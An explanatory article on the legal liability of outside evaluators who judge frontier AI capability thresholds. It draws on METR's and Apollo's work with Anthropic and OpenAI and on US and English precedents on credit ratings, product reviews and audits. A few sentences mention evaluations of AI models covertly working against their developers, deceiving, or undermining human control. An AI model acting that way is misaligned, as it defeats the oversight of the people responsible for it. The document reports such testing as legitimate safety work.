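# Legal liability of outside evaluators who rule on AI capability thresholds

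## What outside evaluators decide and who might sue them

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models, or reviews its safety measures, and reports a finding. Evaluators focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release since GPT-4, released in 2023. By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to let evaluators work on their premises. Their findings can influence whether a model goes on sale and what investors believe about its developer.

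Outside evaluators will get some findings wrong, and a wrong finding can cost somebody money or lead to an injury. Legal liability is the obligation to compensate a person for such harm. Whether an evaluator is liable depends on the job it took on, who relied on its finding, and whether the harm was a physical injury or only a loss of money.

### A threshold and a finding

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires safeguards, a pause or a report. An evaluator makes an adverse finding when it reports that a model has crossed a threshold or that the risk is unacceptable. It gives a clearance when it reports that the model has not crossed the threshold or that the risk is acceptable.

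*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy: whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less firm, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and although the company thought this more likely too high than too low, it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

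METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote on a blog that the threshold looked already crossed, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

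On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended share prospectus that it had itself determined the threshold was met. Zinner notes that the company based this decision on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the technical document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

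So the developer made the decision, having also written the test. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among recent changes to the policy. A claimant who accused METR of error would first have to establish which wording of the threshold METR was applying, and whether the disputed finding was METR's "plausible" or Cotra's stronger statement.

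The measurement was imprecise enough that two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team put Anthropic's recent rate of improvement at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's main benchmark analysis gave about 1.9, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase.

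An evaluator can also accept a developer's conclusion while faulting its evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. Anyone who sued METR over this finding would have to explain away the criticism published with it, even though a reader who looked only at the conclusion would call it a clearance.

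### Who makes the decision

All of METR's reviews are advisory, meaning that the evaluator gives its view and the developer decides. The outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 were also advisory. OpenAI described them as a supplement to its own evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in developers' decisions. In court, this lack of influence would help the evaluator, which could argue that the developer's free choice caused the loss.

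An evaluator in a reporting role answers to a public authority, which makes the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf.

When an evaluator's role is binding, its finding has legal force of its own. The EU already uses binding findings for many medical devices, which a manufacturer cannot sell there until a notified body, a certifier designated by a member state, has issued a certificate. An AI evaluator with that power could not easily argue that someone else made the decision.

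### The evaluators in late 2026

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

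Redaction had already limited what METR could publish in a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. It conceded, in words that Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." This matters legally because an investor or customer who sues normally has to prove reliance, and people who cannot check the evidence have little to rely on except the evaluator's word.

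On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each will do. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

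Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to publicly explain the limits of the work an essential part of the deal.

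Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an evaluator's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce, and it approves the staff who take part. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may read the text in advance and request redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. These terms do not give Transluce the power to stop a release.

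Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks that led to these restrictions, who said both developers had sought significant control over publication out of concern for trade secrets. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that the assessors had very narrow access and could not read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Limited access matters for liability because an evaluator accused of carelessness can point to what the developer withheld, provided it disclosed those limits to its readers.

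Some outside evaluators are government bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers can decline their evaluations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Anyone suing CAISI would face sovereign immunity, the rule that a government can be sued only where it has consented.

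Recent US statutes and bills add another kind of evaluator, the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give licensed IVOs immunity from some claims.

### Two errors and four claimants

A false alarm is a wrong adverse finding, and a missed danger is a wrong clearance. Either can hurt the same four groups of people, though in very different ways.

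| Possible claimant | Loss after a false alarm | Loss after a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Delayed sales, needless safeguards, a lower valuation | Damages it has to pay to others, the cost of withdrawing the model |
| Investors or customers who relied on the report | Shares sold too cheaply, a useful product not bought | Shares bought too dearly, business losses from an unsafe product |
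| Injured strangers | Usually none that they could prove | Death, injury, damaged property |
| A public authority | Money spent on a needless intervention | Emergency costs, damage to public systems |

The developer is the obvious claimant after a false alarm, since it bears most of the loss and knows exactly who wrote the report. But its claim is harder to make because it invited the evaluator in and, in an advisory arrangement, made the final decision itself. Strangers harmed by the model may have suffered most, but they have probably never heard of the evaluator. They will usually sue the developer first because it built the model and has more money. The developer may then sue the evaluator for a share of what it has to pay.

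Investors fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's prospectus shows how a judgment about a threshold can reach people deciding whether to buy shares. Investors who sued would start with the company that made the statement. The evaluator would be at risk mainly if investors could show that they relied on the evaluator's own published finding.

### Negligence, contract and losses of money

Most people without a contract would have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and the most likely tort is negligence. In common-law countries such as the United States and England the claimant has to prove four elements:

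- **Duty.** The evaluator owed the claimant a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people.
- **Breach.** The evaluator fell below the standard of a reasonably competent evaluator.
- **Causation.** The loss would not have happened if the evaluator had done the work properly, and it is not too remote from the mistake.
- **Loss.** The claimant suffered harm of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

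An evaluator that tested carefully and still missed a danger has therefore committed no breach. Breach would be hard to judge in this field because a court normally compares a professional's work with accepted practice, and there is little accepted practice here. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. As a result, a claimant will struggle to name the test that the evaluator should have run, and the evaluator cannot defend itself by showing that it followed the standard one.

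The type of loss matters most when deciding duty. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. Suppose a wrongly cleared model helps an attacker disable a hospital's equipment. An injured patient's lost wages are not pure economic loss, because they result from the injury. A supplier that sells less to the hospital that month has suffered pure economic loss.

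Common-law courts are much slower to find a duty to the supplier, who loses money, than to the patient, who is physically harmed. Physical harm usually affects a limited number of people, but financial harm from one mistake can spread to almost anyone who trades with the victims or reads the report, and the total may be out of all proportion to the fault. Businesses can also use contracts and insurance to protect themselves against financial loss, but a passer-by can't prevent an injury that way. Courts make exceptions, especially when the defendant gave information to a known person for a known purpose. Some legal systems, including France's, have no general rule against recovery for purely financial loss. Where the rule does apply, it is a major obstacle to claims about false alarms, because nearly everything a developer loses through a false alarm is money.

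A claimant who sues under a contract does not need to persuade a court that a duty of care exists, and can ordinarily recover purely financial losses. The contract may require more or less than reasonable care, and the parties can cap damages or exclude some claims. Because a contract generally creates rights and obligations only for its parties, outsiders usually cannot sue on it, and a cap agreed between a developer and an evaluator does not normally bind an injured third party.

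An unpaid evaluator can still be bound by a contract, since exchanging access for confidentiality can be enough to form one. The developer could then sue the evaluator for publishing protected information, even if the finding was entirely accurate. Transluce has disclosed its terms on access, payment, staffing, disputes and redaction, but its summary does not cover who would pay if a third party sued over the report.

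It is unconfirmed whether any court has ruled on a claim against an AI evaluator, and finding out would require a search of court records. But courts have ruled on claims against credit raters, accountants, product certifiers and government inspectors, and a judge hearing a claim against an AI evaluator would probably start from those decisions.

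## The assessed company sues: credit ratings and product reviews

Borrowers have sued credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, over unfavorable ratings, and manufacturers have sued the publisher of the magazine *Consumer Reports* over unfavorable reviews. In three well-known US cases, a school district, a loudspeaker maker and a car maker sued evaluators they had not hired, and none of them collected anything. An AI developer that hired its evaluator has better claims, but its contract may limit what it can recover.

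A developer that blames a false alarm for lost profits could try five claims under US law:

| Claim | What the developer has to prove |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The evaluator broke a term of their agreement and this caused a loss |
| Negligence | The evaluator owed the developer a duty of care, did not meet it, and so caused the loss |
| Injurious falsehood, also called product disparagement | The evaluator told others something false about the model, knowing it was false or not caring, and specific financial losses followed |
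| Defamation | The evaluator told others something false that harmed the developer's own reputation, and was sufficiently at fault |
| Interference with contract or business relations | The evaluator intentionally and improperly caused customers to break a contract or not to make one |

Injurious falsehood and defamation both require that someone other than the developer received the statement, so a finding that stays in a confidential report to the developer supports neither claim. Injurious falsehood covers false statements about the product, such as that a model can write working malware, while defamation covers false statements about the company, such as that it hid its test results.

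### A rating nobody asked for

In 1993 the Jefferson County School District in Colorado refinanced part of its debt by selling new bonds. It had used the rating agency Moody's before, but this time it hired two other agencies. The bonds sold well at first, but less than two hours into the sale, Moody's told its subscribers that the outlook for the district's debt was negative, citing "ongoing financial pressures". Dow Jones repeated this within minutes. According to the district, orders stopped, several buyers cancelled, and it had to offer a higher interest rate, at a net cost of $769,000.

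The district sued Moody's for injurious falsehood and interference. It alleged that Moody's had financial information more than a year old and had published to punish the district for hiring other agencies. According to Education Week (1996), Moody's said it published because it already rated the district's older debt and felt obliged to inform the people who held it.

In *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc.* (1999), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a school district's suit against Moody's, even though the judges assumed that the district's allegations were true. The First Amendment protects an opinion on a matter of public concern unless the opinion states or implies a factual claim that evidence could prove false. Two analysts with the same accurate information can disagree about whether a borrower is creditworthy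 because they weigh factors differently. The district had not disputed the specific facts that Moody's gave, and it could not identify any other false claim that a reasonable reader would have inferred.

The interference claims failed for the same reason. The district argued that it was suing over a pattern of retaliation, not words, but the court replied that a bad motive does not remove an opinion's protection. Interference claims can succeed in other settings. Tushnet (2025), in *Lack of evidence on lost goodwill leads to remittitur*, describes a jury that awarded the storage-products company Sterilite $5.2 million because another company, Olivet, had interfered with its business with Walmart. Such a claim is much less likely to succeed against an evaluator that publishes an honest finding and gains no customers from it.

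The Tenth Circuit ruled for Moody's, but not merely because the agency called its rating an opinion. The court noted that Moody's sells its opinions and said it could be liable for one with "materially false components". This matters for AI evaluators because their reports usually mix facts and judgments. A statement that a model completed 14 of 20 tasks is a factual claim that test logs can disprove. METR's view that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold is closer to a negative outlook on a bond.

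Courts are also more likely to protect an opinion when its author discloses the facts behind it, since readers can then judge the opinion for themselves. Redaction weakens this defense because readers may assume the missing facts are worse than they are. A developer that made the evaluator remove its evidence would have a weak basis for complaint, but a partner or supplier named in the report might have a stronger one.

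### A careless mistake is usually not enough

Even a provably false statement may not lead to liability. In May 1970, *Consumer Reports* reviewed the Bose 901 loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose asked for a retraction, did not get one, and sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, for product disparagement. The trial judge found that the sound actually moved along the wall between the speakers. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*, the engineer who supervised the test testified that this was what he had meant, but the judge found this "impossible to believe". Bose won $115,296 at trial.

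Bose then lost the award on appeal. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the company had not proved actual malice. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or published it with reckless disregard for whether it was true, and has little to do with spite. In practice, recklessness requires that the defendant had serious doubts at the time. The claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. The engineer had described the sound badly and later tried to defend his wording, but this did not prove that he knew it was wrong when the review went to print. The Court also required appeal judges to examine the evidence of malice for themselves, so a developer that wins at trial may have to convince them too.

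Public figures who sue for defamation have to prove actual malice, and a prominent AI developer would almost certainly count as one. The law is less settled for product disparagement. Bose did not challenge the actual malice standard, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the Constitution requires it in disparagement cases, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists, has noted. The gap may not help developers much, because the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, also requires a plaintiff claiming injurious falsehood to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The First Circuit observed, however, that Massachusetts courts had not decided whether to follow the *Restatement* on this point.

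A private report to a few customers gets less protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting firm had wrongly told five subscribers that a builder had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court let the builder keep $350,000 in damages without proof of actual malice, because the report did not concern a public issue. An evaluator that publishes a safety finding may therefore have more legal protection than one that sends the same finding to a few paying clients.

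### Testing until the product fails

Suzuki came closer than most plaintiffs to proving actual malice, with evidence about how a test was designed. In 1988 Consumers Union tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, on a course that simulated swerving around an obstacle. Two professional drivers completed 37 runs without tipping it. A former employee testified that an editor then said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." The organization's technical director drove the course next, and on his tenth run two wheels left the ground. Staff redesigned the course to reproduce the wheel lift, and the Samurai tipped up several times on the new course while the other vehicles did not. *Consumer Reports* rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable".

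Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine repeated the finding in an anniversary issue. The trial judge ruled for Consumers Union without a trial, but a divided Ninth Circuit appeals panel reversed that decision in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003). The panel held that a jury could reasonably conclude that the test was rigged, though it did not make that finding itself. It cited the timing of the redesign, the repeated runs and the staff's pleased reactions when the car tipped. Consumers Union had also borrowed heavily for a new headquarters and used the Samurai story in its fundraising. A financial motive cannot prove actual malice by itself, but the judges thought it supported the other evidence. They also faulted the organization for never answering the criticism that results depended too much on the driver.

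Judge Alex Kozinski and ten colleagues wanted a larger panel to rehear the case. Kozinski called the ruling "the death of consumer ratings". The article had told readers that the Samurai passed the standard course and that the testers had then made the course harder. Kozinski reasoned that a passing car may be safe, or the course may be too easy to reveal the fault, so a conscientious researcher would try a more demanding test.

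Kozinski's argument fits AI evaluation well. When a model fails at a dangerous task, evaluators often try other prompts and tools, because one failure may only mean that they asked badly. But the panel's ruling shows that this could look bad to a jury, especially if a developer's lawyers found a message in which a tester celebrated the first dangerous answer. An evaluator can reduce the risk by reporting the failed attempts along with the successful one, and by answering serious criticism of its method.

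The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2003, and the parties settled in July 2004, before it reached a jury, with no payment and no admission of fault. *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004) quotes the agreed statement, in which Consumers Union said it had never meant that the Samurai "easily rolls over in routine driving conditions".

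### What it costs to win

By September 1999, Consumers Union had reportedly spent more than $10 million defending itself against Suzuki and another car maker, Isuzu, which had together spent more than $25 million. Isuzu's case went to trial, and the jury found some of the magazine's statements false but awarded Isuzu nothing (Parloff 2004). By its own count, Consumers Union had faced 15 lawsuits in its history by the end of 2004 and lost none (Parloff 2004). A small nonprofit evaluator might run out of money before it could win such a case.

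Anti-SLAPP statutes are meant to shorten these suits. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit that aims to silence a critic. Under California's version, a defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then produce evidence that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge dismisses the case and the claimant pays the defendant's legal fees.

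Sharper Image, a retailer, sued Consumers Union in September 2003 over reviews that called its air purifier ineffective. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit 14 months later, finding "no reasonable probability" that the company could prove its case. Sharper Image dropped its appeal and paid $525,000 towards fees and other costs, according to Boehland's *Sharper Image Drops Lawsuit Against Consumers Union*.

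Not every state has a statute this strong, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply such statutes. A developer with a choice of courts could try to sue in one that doesn't offer this protection.

### When the developer hired the evaluator

The software company Compuware was a paying customer of Moody's when it sued the agency for defamation and breach of contract. Moody's had charged it $225,000 in 2000 for rating the company and a loan facility. In August 2002 the agency cut the rating by two levels, to just below investment grade. Compuware complained, among other things, that Moody's report left out $65 million of its investments.

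In *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc.* (2007), the Sixth Circuit found no evidence of actual malice. Moody's had asked Compuware about its biggest business risk, a dispute with IBM, and received one uninformative paragraph. It had also sent the company a draft. Compuware's finance chief protested that the downgrade was unjustified, but the only factual correction she requested was to IBM's name. The judges thought this review made malice much harder to believe, though they did not treat it as consent to publication. OpenAI's right to read Transluce's report in advance could give Transluce similar evidence against a claim of malice.

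The court required actual malice for the contract claim too, so Compuware could not recover for harm to its reputation by relabeling the claim (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court refuses end-run around actual malice standard*, 2007). But an AI developer may be able to distinguish its case. The only written record of Compuware's agreement was a letter and an invoice. A developer's contract might require particular tests, a minimum number of runs or a second reviewer, and an evaluator that skipped one of them would have broken a specific promise. The developer's loss might also be unrelated to its reputation. If it delayed a release because of a confidential report, the loss did not result from what outsiders thought of it.

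A wrong finding by itself breaches the contract only if the evaluator guaranteed accuracy, which few would do. Service contracts more often require reasonable care, so the developer would have to show what a competent evaluator would have done differently.

A negligence claim raises much the same question, and a client can usually establish a duty of care more easily than a stranger can. In the United States, the claim faces another obstacle because many states expect businesses that have a contract to sue under it, rather than for negligence, when their loss is purely financial. These states often make exceptions for established professions such as accounting, but whether AI evaluation would qualify is unsettled. A developer that alleges negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence based on careless false information, must also have relied on the finding itself. A developer that privately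 disbelieved the report would not meet this requirement by showing that it lost sales because customers believed the report.

A negligence claim is even weaker against an evaluator that published without a contract. The developer would be seeking damages for a careless statement about a public issue, but if it sued for defamation, the First Amendment would require it to prove actual malice. Courts have repeatedly refused to let claimants avoid First Amendment rules by choosing a different tort.

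### Caps, indemnities and confidentiality

A liability cap is a contract term that limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fee for the work. Many service contracts also bar recovery of lost profits. US courts generally enforce these terms between businesses, but not when the party they protect committed fraud or, in many states, was grossly negligent. Most false alarms would be honest mistakes, so the cap would usually apply.

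An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from claims by third parties. If a developer indemnifies its evaluator, it agrees to pay when an investor or an injured stranger sues the evaluator. This does not normally stop the developer from suing the evaluator, so an evaluator needs both an indemnity and a cap on what the developer can recover.

An evaluator that breaks a confidentiality term cannot count on free speech as a defense. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him. Commercial contracts often exempt breaches of confidentiality from their cap on liability. Under such a contract, an evaluator could owe more for disclosing accurate information without permission than for carelessly raising a false alarm.

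No AI evaluator is confirmed to have published a contract showing its liability cap or indemnity. The usual formula caps liability at the fee, which is useless for unpaid work like Transluce's because the cap would be zero. The parties would need to agree on a fixed sum or a waiver of claims instead.

### A release delayed by 60 days

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for $400,000. The evaluator reports that a new model has crossed a capability threshold, so the developer's safety policy requires it to hold the model back. Sixty days later, a $200,000 second test shows that a scoring error produced the result. The developer had expected the model to add $1 million a day to its sales, half of which would have been profit after computing and other costs, so it claims $30 million in lost profit for the 60 days.

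The evaluator's lawyers would examine the 60 days first. If the developer needed 15 of them to repair an unrelated software fault, the false alarm caused only 45 days of delay. The lawyers would then ask how many customers waited. In this example, 60 percent of the missing sales took place after the release, so on those sales the developer lost only some interest on the profit.

| Step | Amount |
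|---|---|
| Profit claimed for 60 days | $30.00 million |
| 15 days of delay that would have happened anyway | −$7.50 million |
| Profit on sales that were only postponed | −$13.50 million |
| Interest on that profit, 45 days at 8 percent a year | +$0.13 million |
| Second test | +$0.20 million |
| **Loss the developer can prove** | **$9.33 million** |
| **Recovery under a cap equal to the fee** | **$0.40 million** |

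The parties would argue most about the deduction for postponed sales. AI developers replace their models quickly. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the delayed model spends 45 fewer days on the market, and the developer could say that those sales are permanently lost. A court that fully accepted this would put the loss at $22.7 million, but the cap would still reduce the payment to $400,000. If the contract also excluded lost profits, the developer would recover only the $200,000 for the second test.

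Before any cap applies, the developer has to prove its lost profits with reasonable certainty, though not to an exact figure. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of US, Inc* (1981), a comparison of loudspeaker sales before and after a review persuaded a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. Sales ran at 155 percent of the previous year's level in the four months before the review and 120 percent in the eight months after it. Had the earlier rate continued, Bose would have sold 4,878 systems in those eight months, but it sold 3,780. Bose later lost the award for lack of actual malice.

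The judge attributed 75 percent of the difference, about 824 systems, to the false sentence. He attributed the rest to another criticism that Bose had not proved false and to a cheaper Bose speaker that had drawn away some buyers. At $129 of net income per system, the lost income came to $106,296. The judge added $9,000 for the half a year of working time that the company's founder had spent answering the review.

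An unreleased AI model has no earlier sales to compare, so the developer would have to rely on signed orders, its previous launches and what customers bought once the model was available. It would be even harder for the developer to recover damages for a fall in its valuation. In the Sterilite case, the jury also awarded $8.3 million for lost goodwill, and Tushnet reports that the judge agreed to reduce that award for lack of evidence.

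### The same claim in England

English law has no First Amendment, but a developer would still struggle to recover damages for an evaluator's honest mistake. Malicious falsehood, the English version of injurious falsehood, requires a false statement and malice, which a claimant can prove by showing that the evaluator did not honestly believe the statement or acted mainly from an improper motive. The Colorado school district that accused Moody's of retaliation could have argued improper motive under this test.

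Defamation law is more favorable to the claimant on the burden of proof, because the evaluator has to prove that its statement was true, whereas in the US cases the claimant had to prove it false. But the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and a business has to show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss. A 60-day delay could meet that test if customers left because of a published finding. The evaluator could rely on defenses for honest opinion and for publication in the public interest. The opinion defense requires the statement to indicate its basis at least in general terms, so heavy redaction could also weaken this defense.

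A developer suing in negligence would not have to prove malice. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer owed a former employee a duty of care when it wrote a reference about him. A developer could argue that an evaluator it had hired owed it a similar duty. The argument is much weaker against an evaluator that publishes without being asked and has accepted no responsibility towards the developer.

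England has no general equivalent of California's anti-SLAPP statute. A 2023 Act allows early dismissal only when the speech concerns economic crime. But the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak claims. English judges examine liability caps more closely than most US courts do. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a term that limits liability for negligence must be reasonable, and a judge assessing a fixed cap considers whether the evaluator could have paid more or bought insurance.

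## Investors and customers who relied on a clean report: the accountants' cases

A liability cap binds the developer that agreed to it, but not the banks, investors and insurers that read the evaluator's report. These outsiders usually have no contract with the evaluator and must persuade a court that they were owed a duty of care. Courts have worked out most of the law on this duty in cases about auditors, the accountants who check a company's financial statements and give an opinion on them. An auditor's client pays for the work and supplies the information, and outsiders use the opinion to make financial decisions.

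Suppose an evaluator tests a new model and reports to the developer that the model's hacking ability is below the capability threshold. The developer publishes this finding in the model's system card, a public document describing its tests and risks. A bank reads the card and connects the model to its payment software. While carrying out a routine task, the model exploits a security flaw, and payments stop for two days. The bank spends $12 million on refunds and extra staff. A competent evaluator would have noticed that a broken tool had made the model look harmless. The bank has lost only money, and different rules would apply if the failure had physically injured someone.

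### A rubber importer's balance sheet

In February 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. A Stern employee had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger, and a junior accountant at Touche included them in his total, supposing that they would be checked later. The evidence suggested that nobody ever checked them. The 17 invoices behind the entry had no shipping numbers or customer order numbers.

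Touche knew that Stern borrowed heavily and would show the balance sheet to lenders, and it supplied 32 numbered copies. Nobody told Touche about Ultramares, a finance company that insisted on a certified balance sheet before lending to Stern. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for Touche's negligence.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court set the award aside. Chief Judge Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but held that Touche owed Ultramares no duty of care. Otherwise, he wrote, one slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

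All of this applies to a system card. Thousands of companies may read it, the evaluator doesn't know how much each of them has at stake, and they may use the model for months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. This would limit how long readers could rely on a finding, but not the number of readers or the size of their losses.

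Cardozo distinguished *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy of the certificate. The weighers made a mistake and were liable for what the buyer overpaid, because informing the buyer was the purpose of the job. A bank would have a similar claim if the developer had ordered the test specifically for that bank and the evaluator had sent the bank the results.

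The court also ordered a new trial on fraud. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books, and a jury could find that it had never checked. Accountants who commit fraud can be liable to the lenders and investors they expected to read the certificate. An evaluator that reported test runs it had never carried out could therefore be liable to the bank, though a merely careless one would not be.

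### Known lenders, intended users and foreseeable readers

New York later relaxed its rule slightly. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the court allowed claims by outsiders whose relationship with the auditor came close to privity, the relationship between parties to a contract. The auditor must have known that its client would use the report for a particular purpose and that a known party would rely on it for that purpose. It must also have done something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the reliance. The court allowed a claim by a lender with which the auditors had dealt directly and often, and dismissed one by a lender that had only received the accounts. In a later case, it held that an unsolicited phone call from a lender was not enough.

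The bank in the example would lose under this near-privity test because it never dealt with the evaluator. In the California case *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, Chief Justice Lucas (1992) questioned why the linking conduct should matter. An auditor that knows exactly whom its work is meant to benefit already knows what risk it is taking.

Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* does not require that link. Someone who carelessly supplies false information for business use can be liable to a limited group of people whom they intend to guide, or whom they know their client intends to guide. The loss must come from the transaction they had in mind or a very similar one. The *Restatement* gives examples:

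- An auditor who knows that its client wants a $50,000 bank loan can be liable to the lender, even if nobody has named the lender or the client switches banks.
- An auditor who agrees that only one named bank will see the report is not liable to other lenders who receive it.
- An auditor who does a routine annual audit is not liable to a bank that lends on the strength of it, even though the auditor knows that lenders often use such reports.

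The bank that read the system card is in much the same position as the lender in the last example. It would have a good claim if the developer had told the evaluator that five banks would use the result to decide whether to connect the model to their payment systems.

In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), New Jersey's highest court went much further and held that an auditor owes a duty to anyone it should reasonably foresee receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The judges expected this rule to make audits more careful, and thought auditors could buy insurance and pass the cost to clients. The bank would probably meet this test because developers publish system cards partly for their customers, but an investor who got the same document from a friend might not.

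New Jersey's legislature largely reversed *Rosenblum* in 1995 with a statute that makes accountants liable only if they knew about the particular claimant and acknowledged its reliance. Courts in Wisconsin and Mississippi had also adopted the foreseeability rule, although Wisconsin's judges reserved the right to refuse liability on public policy grounds. The foreseeability rule never spread widely. By 1992 Lucas counted at least nine states with a privity or near-privity rule and at least 17 court decisions in favor of section 552.

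### Osborne Computer and the law in California

California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, adopted the *Restatement*'s approach in *Bily*. The case arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer. In February 1983 the accounting firm Arthur Young issued a clean opinion on Osborne's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. An Arthur Young partner delivered 100 copies of the opinion to Osborne, which was raising money before a planned public offering.

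Investors bought shares in Osborne or lent it money in return for rights to buy shares cheaply. Robert Bily, an Osborne director, paid the founder $1.5 million for shares. Sales then fell because of manufacturing problems and competition from IBM, and Osborne filed for bankruptcy in September.

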